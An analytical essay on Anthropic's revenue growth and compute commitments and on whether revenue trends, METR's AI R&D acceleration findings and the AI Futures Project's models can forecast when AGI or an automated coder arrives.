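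The payments total close to $1 trillion, but the bet Amodei refused to make was $1 trillion a year. Anthropic has not staked itself on another year of tenfold growth. The payments due in the first twelve months come to slightly less than its October run rate of $81 billion. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, they average about $117 billion a year, so revenue would have to rise by less than 50% from that run rate to match them, before any other costs.

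Anthropic's compute commitments depend on its revenue not falling. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stressed that customers can leave at any time while the commitments remain, so a drop in demand would sharply reduce the company's margins. Mowshowitz took the opposite view of the risk in October. He put the commitments at roughly $800 billion, noted that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, and thought it would need still more compute.

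### Patel's change of mind

In November 2026, Patel moved close to Amodei's timeline. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

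Amodei leads with evidence other than sales. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the researchers who used AI most increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day in one summer.

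Patel was most impressed by progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field. Patel grants that these systems are much better at settling questions than at asking deep new ones, a limit the philosopher Toby Ord has stressed. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new training recipe works. Trying thousands of combinations of known ideas could make models a good deal better, even though it would do little for mathematical theory.

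In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) stands by his point about diffusion, maintaining that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness at work. But he now thinks AI can speed up its own development before it can do most people's jobs. If so, revenue could be a poor guide to progress for a while, because the most important work would happen inside the AI companies, where no customer pays for it.

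### The forecast in December 2026

By Amodei's definition, the country of geniuses has not arrived. The definition requires a system that can do any remote job. The Remote Labor Index tests something close to that by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a large rise in thirteen months, but the model still falls short on most of the projects, and a freelance job with a clear end product is easier than the months of independent work Amodei has in mind.

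The METR finding is the best outside evidence that progress has sped up. In February Amodei had guessed that coding models made Anthropic's work 15–20% faster, up from about 5% six months earlier, and he expected the effect to snowball. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The doubling is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

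Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Amodei's remaining doubt in February was about tasks whose results are hard to check, and faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't resolve that doubt.

Anthropic's official range of late 2026 or early 2027 now leaves only a few months for models to go from failing most freelance projects to doing any remote job. Amodei's broader window, which runs to early 2029, looks more plausible than it did in February, though informed people still disagree about it. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, puts the chance above 50% and expects superintelligence next year.

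## Can the revenue trend be used to forecast when AGI arrives?

The revenue trend can give only a very rough forecast of when AGI will arrive. Modest changes in the assumed growth rate move the date by years, and nobody knows what level of revenue would show that AGI exists. Past growth is still decent evidence that AI is becoming much more useful, and one group of forecasters now uses revenue as one of several inputs to a model.

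### Larsen's argument

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, put the case in its simplest form in early 2026:

1. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for three years, to $10 billion at the end of 2025, and may keep growing at that rate.
2. The leading AI company will have revenue of between $100 billion and $10 trillion a year when AGI arrives.
3. So AGI will arrive between the end of 2026, when Anthropic reaches $100 billion on this trend, and the end of 2028, when it reaches $10 trillion.

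Larsen defines AGI as the point at which AI research would slow more if the companies lost their AIs than if they lost their human staff. This is probably easier to meet than Amodei's "country of geniuses" standard, though Larsen thinks the argument works for any reasonable definition.

Larsen expects revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year, but he doesn't know when and can imagine the trend continuing until AGI. He is more confident about the revenue range. Other forecasters extrapolate training compute or benchmark scores, but it is very hard to say how much compute or what score corresponds to AGI. Revenue is closer to what AI does in the world.

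Both ends of Larsen's range are shaky. He set the floor at $100 billion because he thought AGI in 2026 was unlikely, so the early end of his window reflects his judgement about timing, not revenue. For the ceiling, he reasoned that if one company earned about a tenth of world output, the whole AI industry would probably earn 50–100% of it. Current figures suggest a smaller share. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July, and You and Bye, who write for the research group Epoch AI, cite an estimate approaching $200 billion for all generative AI. At that ratio, $10 trillion for Anthropic would mean about $30 trillion for the industry, a little over a quarter of today's world economy.

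### Can revenue keep growing tenfold a year?

Compute is the most concrete reason to doubt that tenfold growth can continue. Anthropic's computing capacity roughly triples each year, so for revenue to grow tenfold, the company has to use a larger share of that capacity for customers or earn more from each unit. If half of the capacity already serves customers, moving the rest over from research can at most double the share. After that, revenue per unit of compute has to grow 3.3-fold every year, or 37-fold over three years.

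This made another tenfold year look hard at the start of 2026, but Anthropic then tripled its run rate in one quarter. Revenue per unit of compute can evidently rise fast, because a better model can do more valuable work on the same chips. Anthropic can also rent capacity from companies that earn less from theirs, as it has from SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. But compute still limits Anthropic, which ran short that spring and paid heavily for short-term capacity in the summer.

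The history of other companies also gives reason to doubt that the trend will continue. Growth above 100% a year is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to You and Bye. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI found only seven US companies in fifty years that went from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales within a decade. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, each took seven years. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, going from $1 billion to $100 billion took Microsoft 28 years, Google 14 years, and TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, six years.

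Anthropic's growth already falls outside that record. Even if its revenue stayed at October's run rate, the company would bring in about $81 billion over the following year, up from $4.6 billion in 2025. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) reports that a search across all industries and eras found no company that had grown organically as fast at that size. Past companies are thus a poor guide to how long this growth will last. Taken literally, their record would imply that no AI company's revenue will ever approach the size of the world economy.

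However, the two surges most like Anthropic's both collapsed. During the pandemic, Zoom briefly doubled its revenue in a quarter from a base above $1 billion a year, and in 2021 Moderna more than doubled its revenue in a quarter from a base of about $7 billion. Anthropic tripled its revenue from $9 billion without a pandemic to push customers towards it, so its growth is more impressive and probably more durable. Nvidia has kept doubling its revenue yearly beyond $100 billion, but its growth comes from the same AI boom, so it hardly counts as a separate example.

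Part of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with OpenAI. To remove this effect, You and Bye add the two companies' run rates together. The combined run rate grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 7.5-fold in 2026 up to August. Comparing Anthropic's own run rates with those totals shows how much of its growth was catch-up.

| Date | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI | Anthropic's share |
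|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $0.087 billion | $2.1 billion | 4% |
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion | $6.5 billion | 15% |
| Start of 2026 | $9 billion | $30 billion | 30% |
| August 2026 | $65 billion | $105 billion | 62% |

In 2024 the total tripled and Anthropic's share of it nearly quadrupled, which together produced growth of more than elevenfold. In 2025 the share doubled. It can't double again from 62%. Even if Anthropic took every one of OpenAI's customers, its next tenfold year would require the combined total to grow about sixfold, and the year after that would require the full tenfold. (Anthropic's true share is somewhat lower, because it books cloud sales in full and OpenAI doesn't.)

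Sixfold growth isn't absurd, given the 7.5-fold pace up to August. But You and Bye caution that growth may have been slowing within the year. The combined run rate rose from $30 billion to about $55 billion in the first quarter, then took around four months to double.

They compare the 2026 surge to the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, when its models were a niche product. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised it to $1 billion a year in 2023, after which growth fell to about threefold. Coding agents may have crossed a similar threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Sales of a new product usually follow an S-curve, taking off and then leveling out once most of the people who want it have it. If each gain in capability opens a new market, such as running large projects or automating office work outside programming, new S-curves will add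 to the old ones and revenue will keep climbing. If not, the coding surge will fade as ChatGPT's did. Anthropic's third-quarter slowdown fits a fading surge, but growth picked up again in October, so it is too early to tell.

Even Anthropic and the lead bank on its share sale forecast growth far below tenfold a year. *Anthropic Expects Mind-Blowing $200 Billion Revenue in 2028 as IPO Looms* (Duprey, 2026) reported the company's forecast in August. Larsen's trend implies about $3.9 trillion for 2028, roughly twenty times as much. The bank, Goldman Sachs, projected revenue of $52 billion for 2026, $136 billion for 2027 and over $600 billion for 2030, according to *Goldman Sachs projects Anthropic revenue above $600B by 2030* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). Such forecasts have been far too low before, since Anthropic reached its 2028 target in September 2026. Still, a bank selling shares has an incentive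 to be optimistic, and Goldman's figures imply that revenue will grow 2.6-fold in 2027 and more slowly after that.

### How much revenue would mean AGI?

Walmart takes in seven times Larsen's $100 billion floor each year without AGI. The comparison is imperfect, because Walmart grows mostly by winning a larger share of existing shopping, while an AI company sells something new. But $100 billion is only about 0.1% of world output, and a company can earn that much with one very good product. A floor of $1 trillion is easier to defend and would narrow Larsen's window to the year between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028.

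Even trillions of dollars in revenue might not require AGI. The world plausibly spends around $10 trillion a year on expertise such as engineering, medicine and law. An AI slightly better than today's, brilliant in some fields and poor in others, might capture much of that after another decade of diffusion, especially if its owner had little competition. Similarly, You and Bye think that if combined revenue passed $300 billion and progress then stopped in August 2027, continued diffusion would still eventually make AI a trillion-dollar industry.

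The best reply is that if Anthropic's revenue reached $10 trillion by 2029, there would have been no time for slow diffusion. Companies couldn't build products around a limited model, reorganise whole industries and drive out slower competitors in two years. An AI that could simply take over a professional's job would need much less of that.

This means the $10 trillion figure can still indicate AGI, but only if revenue reaches it quickly. Reaching it in 2028 would be very strong evidence of AGI, while reaching it in 2034 could be the result of ordinary diffusion. Slower growth therefore both delays the forecast date and weakens the reason for thinking that AGI arrives then.

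Physical work also complicates the forecast, because electricians and builders might still do most of their own work when AI accounts for a fifth of the world economy. Whether that would mean AGI had not arrived depends on the definition. Amodei's definition covers only work done at a computer, and Larsen's covers only AI research.

AGI could also arrive with much less revenue than Larsen expects. Competition might push prices down, so that customers keep most of the value. His definition also depends on AI research, which earns nothing directly. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimates from METR's findings that AI now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Removing the AIs would then slow progress by about 40%. Removing the people would presumably slow it much more, so AGI by Larsen's definition doesn't seem to have arrived,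 even though Anthropic's revenue is close to his $100 billion floor.

### Is the argument circular?

Larsen's critics take him to be arguing that revenue is heading for $10 trillion and only AGI could earn that much, so AGI is coming. They think the same reasoning would prove that a puppy is a mutant. If the puppy has doubled in size over the past few weeks, then on this trend it will soon be bigger than Clifford, the giant red dog of the children's books, and only a mutant could grow that big.

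The logic is valid, but the revenue forecast already assumes that AGI will arrive. If Anthropic can't reach $10 trillion in revenue by the end of 2028 without AGI, then reaching it can't be more likely than AGI by that date. Someone who gives AGI by then a 5% chance must give the revenue forecast at most 5%, and the trend line gives them no new reason to change their mind.

Larsen's defenders point out that every previous puppy stopped growing, while AI could in principle do everything people do for a living. That is a good reason to take AGI seriously, but it is an argument about AI's abilities and doesn't depend on the revenue figures. Another reply is to drop the word "AGI" and claim instead that Claude will take over huge parts of the economy within a couple of years if revenue keeps growing at this rate. That removes the circularity, but it doesn't make the growth any more likely to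 continue.

The objection does not rule out revenue as evidence. Past growth is evidence that AGI is near if that growth was more likely with AGI near than otherwise. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within three years, and that revenue has a 60% chance of growing tenfold in a year if AGI is that close and a 20% chance if it isn't. After seeing revenue grow tenfold in a year, they should raise their 10% to 25%.

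Those numbers are made up, and the main disagreement is about what they should be. A sceptic can say that a very useful product well short of AGI would have sold just as fast so far, so the growth shouldn't change anyone's view much. But the growth does count against the view that AI would remain a niche product. The puppy objection is still right that only past growth is evidence, which includes the $81 billion run rate but not the $10 trillion figure, since that is a guess about the future.

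### How far the date moves

EconoTimes reported an $81 billion run rate for October 31, 2026. From there, reaching $10 trillion would take log(10,000 ÷ 81) ÷ log(annual growth factor) years. The table shows the result for several growth rates.

| Growth per year | Basis for the rate | Reaches $1 trillion | Reaches $10 trillion | Years to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Larsen's assumption | December 2027 | December 2028 | 2.1 |
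| 4.7-fold | Anthropic and OpenAI combined, 2025 | June 2028 | December 2029 | 3.1 |
| Threefold | growth in compute | February 2029 | March 2031 | 4.4 |
| 2.4-fold | Anthropic, end of July to end of October 2026 | September 2029 | April 2032 | 5.5 |
| Twofold | already rare at this size | June 2030 | October 2033 | 6.9 |

At the growth rate of its most recent three months, Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion in 2032, more than three years later than at the rate of its longer record. The $100 billion floor is no longer informative, because Anthropic would pass it by February 2027 at any of these rates.

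Assuming a constant growth rate is also generous. Suppose revenue grows tenfold over the next year, and each later year's growth factor is the square root of the previous year's. Revenue would then grow 3.2-fold in the second year, 1.8-fold in the third, and so on. Total growth would never exceed a hundredfold, so Anthropic's revenue would level off at about $8 trillion, below Larsen's ceiling.

### Revenue or task length?

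The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published AI 2027, has cautiously moved towards using revenue. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a simple extrapolation of the frontier companies' combined revenue. Starting at $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, revenue would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave this some weight but based its model on METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

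People who prefer to forecast from revenue argue that it is harder to game than a test, and that the size of the world economy gives it a natural endpoint. One objection is that the forecast depends on the company chosen, since Nvidia's revenue gives a different date from OpenAI's. Start-ups' growth also normally slows as they get bigger, so a constant growth rate is a strange default. Predicting when growth will slow means thinking about what AI can do, which the extrapolation was supposed to avoid. Time horizons, which track the length of tasks AI can complete, measure ability more directly, but they have no clear endpoint, because it isn't obvious that any particular task length would mean AI could replace a company's programmers.

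By August 2026, the group was using both. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a narrower milestone than AGI. The revenue method has three steps:

1. Fit a curve relating the leading AI company's revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. So far, revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points.
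2. Guess how much revenue the leading company will have when the Automated Coder arrives, and read the matching score off the curve.
3. Use the rest of the model, which covers compute, research staff and AI's own contribution to research, to estimate when AI will reach that score.

This improves on Larsen's version because revenue depends on capability instead of the calendar. The forecast moves later if data-centre construction slows and earlier if AI speeds up research. At the time, the index was rising about 15 points a year, which would give tenfold annual revenue growth. The forecasters expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold as their median. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the curve leaves out changes in profit margins and in the share of compute that serves customers. It also acknowledges that the relationship between capability and revenue may not be exponential even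 if those stay constant.

The forecasters gave more weight to a third method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings and leads to May 2028. This endpoint is also a guess, but the forecasters thought it much less uncertain than the revenue or task length that would match an Automated Coder.

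All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs and ran them through the same model. They admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their overall medians for the Automated Coder still ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Eli Lifland).

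In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's revenue run rate was growing at an annualised rate of 2.4-fold. If the index had sped up as much as METR found Anthropic's models had, the curve would imply revenue growing a hundredfold a year. This suggests that capability can accelerate suddenly without revenue growth doing the same. It doesn't refute the link between the two, because METR looked at well-specified tasks and customers take time to adopt new models.

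In their November update, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier. They now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The biggest reason for the change was METR's report. None of the simple models the forecasters list extrapolates revenue.
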